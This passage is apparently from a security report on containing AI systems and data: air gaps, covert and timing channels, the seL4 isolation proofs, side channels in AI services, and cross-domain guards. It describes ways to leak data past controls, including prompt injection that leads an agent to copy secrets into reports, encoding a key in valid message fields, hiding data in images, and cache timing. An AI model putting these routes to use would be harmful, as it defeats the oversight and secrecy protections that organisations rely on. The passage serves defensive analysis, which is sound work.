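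It is also unclear which version of the model was tested. The Associated Press calls it only Mythos, while TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* names Mythos Preview, not the newer Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware dates the test to 11 June, but that is the day Warner spoke about it, so the date may be a mistake.

No official has said publicly whether the systems were air-gapped. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that the government has not disclosed which systems were affected. The word "classified" describes the information on a system, not its connections, so a classified system is not necessarily air-gapped. The main US classified networks are separate from the public internet, but they link computers at many sites, and some exchange data with less secret networks through filtering devices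 called cross-domain guards. A network with such a link is not strictly air-gapped.

If the testers started inside the networks, as Joshi's official suggested, the exercise provides almost no evidence about whether Mythos could cross an air gap, but better evidence about what could happen after something had crossed. Organisations may tolerate old or badly configured software on an isolated network because they expect the gap to keep attackers out. A tool that finds flaws in hours would make that tolerance more dangerous. It would also help defenders find the flaws first, although they would then have to carry more fixes across the gap.

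### Running an AI model inside the gap

An organisation can also put an AI model on the isolated network. To do this, it needs a copy of the model's *weights* (the numbers the model learned in training), software to run them, and enough computing power. Employees can then use the model on secret documents without sending them to an outside company. The air gap separates the model and the documents from outside networks, but no longer from each other.

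A model inside the gap should also keep working if its maker withdraws the service, whereas a customer that relies on an outside service can lose access without any choice. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits on it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency may have been using the model over an outside connection, but it could also have been running its own copy and switched it off under orders.

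The weights have to come from outside, and for a large model they can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The recipient can calculate a short code from the files, called a checksum, and compare it with the supplier's. A match is good evidence that nobody altered the files on the way. It doesn't show how the model will behave, and nobody can yet reliably determine that by examining the weights. An air gap doesn't protect against tampering before delivery, which the Pentagon feared, because the customer brings the model in deliberately. The customer will also want newer versions, and each is another large delivery to check.

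A developer's staff may come in with its model. Tom's Hardware cites a *Financial Times* report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for particular uses. This may be sensible, and the agency presumably vets the engineers, but it lets the developer's staff influence a system that its servers can't reach.

An air gap is much better at keeping information in than at keeping malicious instructions out. If a document that the model reads contains a prompt injection, an agent on the isolated network can't email a secret to the attacker, but it might still alter a record or write a misleading summary. It might also copy secret material into a report that an employee later carries out on a drive, much as employees unknowingly carried data out for the frameworks in ESET's study. A person who reviewed the report before it left could catch this if the material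 was recognisable.

An air gap also does not separate people on the same side of it. If a manager's redundancy list and an ordinary employee's files are on one isolated network, an assistant with access to both could show the list to the employee. To prevent this, the organisation would need permissions within the network, and these would have the same weaknesses as permissions anywhere else.

### What an inspector can check

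An air gap is easier to inspect than most other kinds of separation, because much of it is visible. An inspector can follow each network cable, look for wireless equipment, and see whether the organisation has removed or blocked unused USB ports. Windows and other operating systems can record the devices that people plug in, and the inspector can compare those records with the organisation's transfer log, which should show who moved which files, when, and on whose authority. A device that appears in the computer's records but not in the log is a clear reason to investigate.

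This evidence has limits even when everything matches. Someone may connect a phone the morning after an inspector finds the cables in order. The log covers declared transfers, and in the most common kind of attack that ESET described, it could show an authorised employee making a routine transfer with an approved drive. To find out whether that drive had carried malware, an inspector would have to examine the drive and the computers, and might still miss a program that nobody had seen before. The checks reveal even less about an AI model on the isolated network, since a complete record of how its weights arrived does not show how it will respond to a particular document.

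Checking cables, ports and transfer logs would not reveal that an engineer had typed from memory an answer from Claude into an air-gapped network. Contractors' enclaves have the same weakness.

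## Covert channels and what the seL4 kernel proof covers

Organisations that can't justify an air gap often run an AI tool on the same machine as data it must not reach, and rely on the operating system to keep them apart. Programs on that machine share a processor, memory and a clock, and one program can pass information to another through its effect on any of these, without opening a forbidden file or sending a message.

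### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) is the classic account of this difficulty. A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to whoever owns the program. An employer that lets an outside company's AI assistant read a redundancy list is in much the same position. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike poor work, which shows up as wrong answers.

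Lampson listed ways for data to escape and sorted them into three kinds. *Storage* channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outside program can read. An ordinary file is one example, and AI agents that leave notes for each other in a shared service use the same kind of channel. Even a file that the service may only read can carry data. If the system blocks writes to a file while another program has it open, the service can signal a one or a zero by opening or closing the file.

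*Legitimate* channels carry information that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. A service could hide a few bits of the customer's data in the amount it charges. Many AI services charge by how much text they process, so a usage report from an otherwise sealed assistant would be a legitimate channel.

*Covert* channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". In Lampson's example, the service alternates between heavy and light use of the machine, and a program running alongside it can detect the resulting changes in its own speed. Other activity on the machine makes the signal noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code will still get the message through as long as the service has some effect on the system's speed, however small.

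Engineers now use "covert channel" for storage channels as well as Lampson's narrower kind, which they call *timing channels* because the receiver has to measure how long something takes. The laboratory methods for sending data across an air gap by sound or radio emissions are covert channels too.

The simplest remedy in Lampson's note is total isolation, where the confined program never calls any other program. This is impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. A weaker rule lets the confined program call others, but any that the customer doesn't trust must also be confined. Ignoring this rule creates transitive paths, like the browser tab on the employee's laptop.

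The customer still has to trust the operating system, whose designers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. For the channels they did find, the customer could decide in advance what outsiders would observe, such as how long the program appears to run, and the operating system could slow the program down to match. Lampson expected this to be inefficient, and suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might limit the channels' capacity instead.

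### Capacity and the Orange Book

*Channel capacity* is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, usually in bits per second. Suppose a sender makes R signals a second, each a one or a zero, and the receiver misreads a fraction p of them at random. The capacity is then

C = R × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)).

If the sender transmits ten signals a second and the receiver misreads one in ten, C is about 5.3 bits per second. Noise slows the leak, but C reaches zero only when the receiver misreads half the signals, which is no better than guessing.

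How much a given capacity matters depends on what is leaking:

| What leaks | Size | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 bits | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The weights of a 100-gigabyte AI model | 800 billion bits | about 25,000 years | about 250 years |

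These two rates come from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, which set standards for computers that hold information at several classification levels. Its guidance treats a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a system that can leak secrets as fast as a terminal displays them can hardly be called secure. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. The guidance recommends recording the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds, where possible, so that administrators can detect leaks and respond to them.

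The Department could have required computers to have no covert channels, but few useful ones would have passed. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in a 1975 reply to Lampson. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on speed, but closing covert channels would carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". In principle, the system could show each program an artificial clock that depended only on that program's own activity. Lipner was unsure this could work, because the people using the machine have their own sense of time.

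*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there is often no bug to fix. It also points out that a malicious person with a high clearance doesn't need a covert channel, because they can already read the secrets. The main worry is therefore a planted malicious program that can read secret data but has no permitted way to send it out.

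The thresholds suit documents much better than keys. A channel just inside the acceptable limit would take most of a working day to leak a page, but only a little over four minutes to leak a key that might unlock thousands of pages. A single bit is enough to reveal whether a particular employee is on a redundancy list.

### Noninterference

A capacity limit tells an organisation how fast a leak could be. Proving that there is no leak requires an exact definition, usually noninterference: changing the secret inputs never changes what an observer at the lower level sees. Let h stand for the secret inputs, l for the ordinary ones, and O(h, l) for everything the observer sees when the system runs on both. The system has the property if

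O(h, l) = O(h′, l) for every l and every pair h and h′.

Integrity takes the same form, with untrusted inputs in place of the secret ones and the protected system as the observer.

Whether a program satisfies noninterference depends on what O includes, so two people who define O differently could prove and disprove it for the same program and both be right. A program that reads the redundancy list and then prints today's date passes if O is only the printed text, because the date is the same whatever the list contains. If the program takes a second longer to print when Jones is on the list, it still passes under that definition, but it fails if O also includes the time at which the text appears.

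### What the seL4 theorem states

seL4 is probably the strongest case of proved isolation in a working operating system. It is a *microkernel*, the core of an operating system cut down to a few essential jobs, such as sharing out memory and processor time and passing messages between programs. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, published what was to their knowledge the first complete machine-checked proof of information flow security for a general-purpose microkernel. It applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that make up the kernel. Earlier proofs of this kind had covered only a hand-written model of the code.

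An administrator divides an seL4 machine into *partitions*, each with its own programs and memory, and writes a policy listing which partitions may send information to which. The theorem holds for any partition p and any number of steps n. It compares two possible states of the machine, s and t, that look the same to p, to the scheduler (which decides which partition runs), and to every partition that the policy allows to influence p during those n steps. After n steps, the resulting states still look the same to p. Since s and t may differ in every secret held by the remaining partitions, none of those secrets can have reached p.

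The policy can also force information through an intermediary. For example, it might let a personnel partition send data to a review partition, and the review partition send data to an AI assistant, with no direct route between personnel and the assistant. The theorem then guarantees that information from the redundancy list can reach the assistant only through the review partition, but not that the review partition removes the names.

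Murray and colleagues assumed that every program running on top of the kernel is malicious, that all of these programs cooperate, and that the attacker knows the whole system's code and configuration, lacking only the contents of the other partitions. An AI agent that follows an injected instruction is no worse than the programs the theorem already allows for. This makes seL4 attractive for containing unpredictable software.

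### How the proof works and what it cost

The team proved the theorem for an abstract specification of the kernel, which describes what each operation does and is much simpler than the code. An earlier proof had established that the C code behaves only in ways the specification allows. The two proofs can be combined into a result about the code, but secrecy does not always carry over from a specification to code that satisfies it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a specification that lets a random number generator return any integer. Code that returned somebody's secret would satisfy it. The seL4 team therefore had to remove from the specification every such open choice whose outcome a program could observe.

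That alone took about 23 person-months. The whole information flow project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work, on top of roughly 25 person-years for the earlier proof about the C code. All of this work covered fewer than 9,000 lines of code, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions.

The work also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own reference could learn whether any others remained. Testers could easily have missed this because nothing malfunctions. The team fixed it by requiring an extra, permanently inactive copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, and proved this was enough.

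### What the proof assumes

The 2013 proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. It covers a machine with a single processor core. It also assumes that the administrator has set up the machine to match the policy, and that only the timer can interrupt the processor. Because devices can't notify programs, programs must keep checking whether a device has something for them.

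The 2013 proof also assumes that devices don't use *direct memory access*, which lets a device read and write the machine's memory without going through the processor. The kernel can't control those reads and writes. Large AI models normally run on graphics processors that fetch their data this way, so an organisation that ran its own model like this on an seL4 machine would not meet the proof's conditions. Murray and colleagues suggested that newer hardware for restricting devices might allow them to relax the assumption.

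The proof's list of assumptions is still a great help to an inspector, who can check those assumptions instead of searching the kernel for unknown leaks. The inspector has to confirm that the configuration matches the policy, that the right interrupts are off and that no device has direct access to memory, and any of these checks can fail.

The proofs now cover newer processors. In 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, the family used in most phones. The same year, version 17.0.0 of the kernel fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover even in verified ones. Anthropic had reported a number of these problems. Some of the changes affected security, so even users who had been told that seL4 was "proved secure" had good reason to install the update.

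The proof also has a gap above the kernel. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that what developers would expect from seL4's reference manual is "not quite yet what's been proved". The C code matches the abstract specification, but nobody has fully proved that the specification matches the manual's English descriptions of each operation. Researchers at UNSW Sydney, where seL4's original team now works, are developing that proof.

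The largest exclusion is timing. O, as defined above, includes what a program can read from memory and the processor's registers, and a coarse count of timer ticks, but not how long each operation takes. Murray and colleagues acknowledged this and named timing channels that certainly existed in seL4, including one through shared caches. A program could also overrun its turn by making a kernel request just before the turn ended, which delayed the next partition by an amount that partition could measure.

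### Time protection

A *cache* is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. When one program runs, it pushes some of another program's data out of the cache, and the other program can later detect the slowdown in its own work. This happens without either program reading the other's memory and without any error in the kernel. The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, used this kind of channel to get secrets out of ordinary processors.

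*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) argues that operating systems should routinely prevent such leaks, just as they stop programs from reading each other's memory. The proposal has three main parts. The kernel divides the larger caches so that each security domain has its own share. Whenever it switches domains, it clears the small caches and similar components inside the processor core, which are too small to divide. Clearing a cache takes longer when it contains more changed data, so the length of the switch would otherwise leak information. To prevent this, the kernel makes every switch last as long as the slowest possible one.

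Ge built this into an experimental version of seL4 and tried it on Arm and x86 processors, the two families that run most phones and PCs. It worked well where the hardware supported it, but none of the processors offered a way to clear everything inside the core. Some components could not be switched off either, so a few channels stayed open whatever the kernel did. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposed a contract with chip makers and claimed that a proof would be possible on hardware that met it.

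Buckley and colleagues supplied a large part of that proof in 2023. A processor's exact sequence of memory accesses cannot be known in practice, because manufacturers keep the details secret and change them between models. The researchers instead worked with the set of all addresses that a domain might access, and showed that no sequence of accesses within the set could leak information to another domain. They proved that the system enforces time protection if the kernel's model is secure and keeps track of these addresses, and if the hardware meets the stated requirements. They had not yet shown that seL4 meets the conditions on the kernel.

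They also measured one channel on a research processor with a special instruction for clearing the core. When two domains shared a copy of the kernel, each signal carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit. Leaking a 256-bit key would therefore take at least 27,000 signals, or about 27 seconds at a thousand signals a second. With separate copies of the kernel, the measured capacity fell to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, which is what random error alone would produce. This is good evidence about this channel on this processor, but it has the usual limits of a test.

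Nobody has yet proved that seL4 is free of timing channels, and work on the remaining proof has been slow. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the team had dropped its original approach, which tracked the addresses the kernel touched. This tracking changed the kernel's specification in more than 125 places, and many of the existing proofs relied on nothing changing there. More than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired some. The new approach fixes the permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel never refers to anything outside them. The team was still working on that proof for the abstract specification, with the C code to follow.

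The current work also starts with domains that never communicate, which would be of little use to most AI assistants. Suppose the policy lets a personnel system send data to an assistant but forbids anything in return. If they share memory, the assistant changes the cache's contents just by reading its messages, and the personnel system can detect the change. Sison describes a prototype that avoids this leak by copying the data between separate areas of memory during the switch. Proving that this works is one of the team's next steps.

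Suitable hardware now exists. Sison lists an instruction that clears the core and waits for a fixed time, a large cache that the kernel can divide flexibly, and a way to clear one share of that cache without touching the others. Cheshire, a platform developed with ETH Zürich using the open RISC-V processor design, has all three. Employers can't expect to find them in office laptops. The company Neutrality, which recently joined the seL4 Foundation, is developing an seL4-based cloud platform with a mathematical proof of isolation between customers on commodity hardware. Without these features, any such proof would presumably have to leave out at least some timing channels.

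### Shared caches in AI services

Commercial AI services also run many customers' work on shared machines, mostly without proof of separation. Some use *prompt caching*, in which the service keeps some of the intermediate results from processing a prompt and reuses them to respond faster to another prompt that begins with the same text. If all customers share one cache, one customer may be able to infer from a fast response that another has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

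In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues checked 17 providers for this, as reported in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They timed 250 responses to prompts that might already be in the cache, because they had just sent similar ones, and 250 responses to new prompts of random letters. If a provider had no cache, the two sets of times should have followed the same distribution. The researchers reported a cache only if chance would produce such a large difference less than once in 100 million tests. They first used a single account, then separate accounts within one organisation, and finally unconnected accounts.

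Tests detected caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared the cache among all customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

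The leak was narrow. An attacker who already had a particular text in mind could, in principle, find out whether another customer had recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The researchers could not reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word, because one wrong guess ruins the match and each guess puts the attacker's own text into the cache, which spoils any second attempt. Detection was also no better than chance for short prompts. Gu and colleagues thought an attack might be easier against standard forms in which only a name or a few personal details vary, and a list of redundancies could well begin with such a form.

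Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The researchers recommended a separate cache for each user, the same remedy as dividing a processor's cache between domains. A provider could also delay fast responses so that they take as long as slow ones, as seL4 does when it waits after clearing a cache. Customers would lose the speed gained from caching, but the provider would still save computing power.

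Companies whose provider shares caches within an organisation can protect themselves by opening separate organisations for different groups of staff. The personnel department's prompts would then leave no trace in a cache that other employees use.

This is one of the few cases where outsiders have checked the separation inside a commercial AI service, and each test cost less than ten dollars. However, the timing test can miss a cache. It found no difference at DeepSeek, which openly used a cache and reported in its responses when a prompt had matched. DeepSeek's cache was separate for each user, so no customer was at risk from another.

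### Topics visible in encrypted traffic

Giving each customer a separate cache does not protect the network traffic between the customer and the service. Services encrypt this traffic, but standard encryption hides only the content of each message. It adds a fixed amount to the message's length, so anyone watching the network can work out how long each message is and see when it was sent. Most chat services send the answer a few words at a time as the model produces it, which gives a watcher a long series of lengths and times.

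*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested whether this series reveals what a conversation is about. The watcher might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. A leak of this kind is a *side channel*, meaning that information escapes from ordinary software with no malicious program sending it.

The researchers used an AI model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted responses. They then trained classifiers to distinguish responses to the target question from responses to the unrelated ones, and tested them on wordings of the target question that the classifiers had not seen.

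*Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall* is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier's precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, where guessing would score about 50%. Its average precision was 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models, possibly because these services group words differently before sending them.

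On a real network, very few conversations would be about any one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated results for 10,000 ordinary conversations to each one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, they projected a precision of 100% while catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations. This projection is uncertain because even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 in 11,716. At that rate, a watcher who caught a fifth of the target conversations might get about 13 false alarms for each correct detection. The researchers advised interpreting their results conservatively. They also expected attacks to improve with more data, and had not tried longer conversations, which probably reveal more.

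McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random text to each message to disguise its length, sending words in larger groups, and mixing in dummy messages. Each lowered the average precision by between 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, which proved especially hard to protect. With random text, for example, it fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. They judged that this probably removed the practical risk from current methods, though precision of 92.9% means that plenty of information remains in the traffic. Sending words in groups of five or more worked much better for most of the other models they tested. Dummy messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

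The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. The study appeared in November. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or did not name them, so customers of any other service would have to ask the provider what it had done, or record and analyse their own traffic.

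## Cross-domain guards between classified networks

Governments keep information of different classification levels on separate networks, but some of it has to move between them. A cross-domain guard inspects all data sent between two such networks and blocks whatever its rules don't allow. If an AI tool runs on a Secret network, guards should keep Top Secret material from reaching the tool and keep the tool from sending Secret material to an unclassified network.

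If these networks stayed disconnected, their users would carry files across on removable media, which the attackers in ESET's study exploited. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a presentation by a Pentagon official, includes reducing leaks and infections from removable media among the reasons to install a guard. Armed forces also have to share information with allies, and parts of one weapon system may work at different classification levels. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) adds that an organisation may want to monitor several networks from one place.

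Engineers call the more sensitive network the *high side* and the less sensitive one the *low side*. The Directorate warns that someone on the low side can send up malicious software that then sends secrets back down.

### Guards and firewalls

Like a guard, a firewall filters traffic between networks, but it normally connects networks at the same classification level and allows many kinds of traffic. According to Adam, a firewall restricts connections that are open by default, while a guard allows exceptions between networks that are closed to each other by default. A firewall mostly uses a packet's address and type to decide whether to forward it. A guard reads the content instead of forwarding packets, allows only a few services such as email or file transfer, and can change the classification label on what it passes. Commercial testing is enough for a firewall, but a guard needs special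 testing and authorisation by the US government.

Some cross-domain systems only let a person view another network. According to Adam, these *access* systems are the most numerous in use. The user sits at a high-side computer, which sends keystrokes and mouse movements to a low-side machine and receives an image of its screen. This reverses the virtual desktop arrangement in the CMMC rules, where the less protected laptop displays the more protected system. An AI assistant that recorded the high-side screen would see low-side material, which is usually harmless. An agent that controls the keyboard is a greater risk, because it could type a secret into the low-side window.

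### One message through a guard

Suppose an AI planning tool on a Secret network needs ship positions from a Top Secret network but must not learn how they were obtained. A guard between the two networks might handle each report as follows.

1. **The guard ends the connection.** The high-side computer connects to the guard, not to the planning tool. The guard extracts the report and discards the network wrapping around it, which has spare space that could carry hidden data. Engineers call this a *protocol break*.
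2. **It rebuilds the content.** The guard writes a new message with only four fields: the ship's name, latitude, longitude and speed. A comment about the source disappears because the new format has no place for it.
3. **It checks each field.** The name must be on an approved list, and a latitude above 90 degrees fails. The guard may also round the position, in case its precision would reveal what kind of sensor produced it.
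4. **It checks the label.** A rule might say that position reports from this sender may go down to Secret once the guard has removed everything else. If the report's label and sender match the rule, the guard gives the new message a Secret label, which is an automated form of declassification.
5. **It releases or holds the message.** The guard opens a separate connection to the Secret network and sends the message. If a check has failed, it rejects the message or passes it to a human reviewer, and records what happened.

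The fourth step depends on somebody having labelled the report correctly. A digital signature can show who applied the label and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the label is correct.

Lockheed Martin developed Radiant Mercury, a system of this general kind used mainly by the US Navy. It passes information from more highly classified networks to less classified or unclassified ones. Around 2010 it ran on a version of the Solaris operating system that attaches security labels to programs and files. Public descriptions don't include its current rules or how often it has released information it should have blocked, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

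### One-way links

A guard's checks are software, which can have bugs. A *data diode* uses hardware to restrict data to one direction. In the simplest design, a fibre-optic cable has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no equipment for sending light back. Even if an attacker controlled every computer on both sides, no data could return through that cable.

An inward data diode lets a classified network receive documents and software updates without sending anything out. This protects confidentiality but not integrity, because malicious software or a document containing a prompt injection can enter the same way. An outward diode suits a power station that has to publish its readings but must not accept outside commands. It protects the station's integrity, but secret files can leave through it along with the readings.

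The sender on a data diode also gets no confirmation that a file has arrived. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed a device that lets brief acknowledgements back through, but a malicious program could create a covert channel by delaying them to send signals. Some companies sell "logical" diodes, in which a microkernel enforces the one-way flow. These depend on the kernel and its configuration being correct, while an inspector can confirm that a hardware diode is one-way largely by looking at it.

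A data diode passes data in only one direction, so an organisation could use one to bring a model's weights into a classified network, but not to chat with a model outside it, which requires traffic both ways. For two-way traffic, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025) require separate upward and downward paths, with independent checks on each, wherever a Secret or Top Secret network connects to a different security domain.

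### Why free text is harder to check

A tester can check a fixed format completely. Suppose the ship report gives latitude and longitude in whole minutes of arc and speed in whole knots from 0 to 60, and the approved list has 200 names. Latitude then has 10,801 possible values, longitude has 21,600, speed has 61 and the name has 200. If the guard checks each field separately, a tester can try all 32,662 permitted values in a few minutes, along with a wide range of forbidden ones.

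A valid message can still carry a secret. The four fields allow about 2.8 trillion combinations, so each report can hold up to 41 bits of information. A malicious program on the high side could leak a 256-bit encryption key by encoding it in invented positions across seven reports, all of which would pass. The guard could make this harder by comparing each report with the last one and holding any that shows a ship moving impossibly far, such as across an ocean overnight.

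Free text has no comparable limit. A message of only 200 characters, using just lower-case letters and spaces, has about 10²⁸⁶ possible versions. Even if a guard could list them all, no simple rule would identify the ones that reveal a secret. Many guards search for forbidden words, such as the code name of an operation, but a writer can describe the operation without naming it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that word lists alone will not stop someone deliberately removing data.

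Images can hide much more data. Changing the last bit of each colour value in a photograph makes no visible difference, and an uncompressed 12-megapixel image has 36 million of these values, enough to hide about 1,500 pages of text. The guard can scramble those bits or compress the image, but there are many other ways to hide data. The Directorate therefore concludes that a system handling complex files can reduce the capacity of these hidden channels but is unlikely to eliminate the risk.

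The output of an AI model is usually free text, and its sources can also be hard to trace. A human author generally knows which secret documents went into a report, but a model may have drawn on dozens of documents that the person asking never opened, and may combine them into a sentence that appears in none of them.

Organisations deal with complex files mainly by simplifying them and having people read them. A vendor brochure, *Secure UK government networks & systems*, describes an older British pattern for importing data, in which one component turns a complex file into a simpler form and another verifies the result. For instance, turning a document into plain text removes any program hidden in it, but not a prompt injection, which is itself plain text.

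One of the first guards, in the late 1970s, sent email out of a classified system only after a person had read it. A reviewer can recognise a secret even when it's phrased in an unfamiliar way, but can't see data hidden in a photograph and will get tired. People can also review transfers afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate requires organisations to examine a sample of transfer records at least every three months, which may reveal a faulty rule but can't undo earlier leaks.

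### How governments approve guards

In the United States, an NSA office sets the requirements for guards under a programme called Raise the Bar and updates them every year. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the requirements cover the design, testing and use of every cross-domain system that protects US classified information, as well as systems for export.

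A new guard first goes to a laboratory that the office has certified. Adam describes a process that starts with a request and funding, followed by a document review and a visit to the developer, then testing and a review of the results. A full assessment covers every feature, even those the customer doesn't plan to use. If the developer later changes the guard, the laboratory may test only the changes.

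A guard that passes goes on an approved list, but that doesn't authorise anyone to switch it on. Assessors also test it at the site where it will operate, or where technicians configure it before delivery, because even a well-built guard will release the wrong messages if one of its rules is badly written. Officials also judge the risk of that specific connection. The organisation then has to install updates, accept compliance visits and renew its approval every year.

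Adam tells programmes to expect a new guard to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars, so most buy an existing one or pay to have one modified. Exact prices and test results are rarely public.

Approvals are also narrow. ExecutiveBiz reported that two Forcepoint products had passed laboratory assessment for "Secret and Below" connections. One moves structured files between machines at 9 gigabits per second, and the other handles unstructured files such as PDFs. That result alone would not justify connecting either product to a Top Secret network. The Australian Signals Directorate calls it a common misconception that one design fits every purpose, and says that the risk assessment for one system does not automatically transfer to another. A guard approved to pass ship positions would need a new assessment before it carried an AI model's written answers.

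Outsiders can't check much of this. The NSA keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a government network. It also researches threats to guards, but lists no findings on its public page. Testers who know the full requirements and can examine the product probably produce much better evidence than a contractor's signed statement, but the public has to take their conclusions on trust.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) changed the legal basis for the NSA's role in June 2026. It cancelled two earlier directives that had given the agency that role and gave its director a similar one. The director now sets requirements for cross-domain systems through a committee of senior officials, and must test products before approving them. The memorandum also covers "alternative technical solutions" for separating security domains, which allows for methods other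 than guards.

Australia publishes more of its rules. The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations must test a gateway between networks after every configuration change and at least every six months. An independent assessor must also examine the gateway at least every 24 months. For Top Secret gateways, the Directorate or its delegates do this.

*Cross domain approach and architecture* (May 2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to consider the whole route that data takes, since a cross-domain system is more than an appliance between two networks. A guard that tests well can still fail to protect a network that has another, unguarded connection. The NCSC had earlier published 13 principles, each describing a protection against one type of attack. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reported that assessors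 should measure a product against them for a specific use. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the new guidance largely replaces these principles for new designs, but the NCSC will keep using them to assess products in the medium term.

### AI models inside each network

The simplest way to use AI at several classification levels is to put a separate copy of a model on each network, so questions and answers never have to cross a guard. The US government is doing this on a large scale. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, would provide AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most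 highly classified systems.

Separate copies of a model stay isolated only if nothing passes between them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to begin setting up shared exchanges for AI data and models by early October, "accessible across multiple enclaves", but did not explain how models would move between enclaves. When a commercial model moves up to a more secret network, the main concern is tampering. Moving a model down is much riskier if anyone has trained it further on secret documents, because its weights may contain parts of them. A guard can check a weights file's size, format and signature, but no known inspection can show that the model has memorised nothing secret.

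The same memorandum ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days. It also called for a classified annex, so some rules for AI across classification levels may never be public.

### Classification tags in search indexes

A model on a classified network usually needs access to that network's documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software splits documents into short passages and stores them in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. If the index contains material above the user's clearance, the model may summarise it in an answer, so the user can learn what a secret document says without opening it.

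Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions describes this risk in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026). He proposes tagging every passage with its classification, its source and the restrictions on who may see it. The search software compares these tags with the user's permissions and withholds anything the user may not read. The check has to happen before the passage enters the model's context, because a model that has read a secret can't be relied on to keep it out of the answer.

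Many organisations build a separate index for each classification level. Wilcom argues that this duplicates data and loses useful context, and that a single index with strict filtering is safer and easier to expand. The point about context is fair, since an analyst cleared for everything would get better answers from one index, but the safety claim is much less convincing. One wrong tag or a bug in the filter of a single index can expose Top Secret material to someone with a lower clearance. If the indexes were on separate networks, that material would also have to pass through a guard.

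A working filter can still reveal secrets if a passage has the wrong tag. A document may have one secret paragraph among twenty ordinary ones, and software that splits the document badly could separate that paragraph from its marking. An answer can also reveal a secret when every tag is correct, because several unclassified facts, such as the dates on which three ships left port, can add up to a classified one. An inspector can test the filter with accounts at each clearance level and marked test documents, but this won't find real documents with the wrong tags.

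### AI as a filter

An AI model could also help decide what may cross. It could recognise a paraphrased secret that a word list would miss, and read far more than any team of reviewers could. Suppose 10,000 reports leave a network each day and ten contain a secret. A filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would leave a reviewer with about 109 reports to read instead of 10,000.

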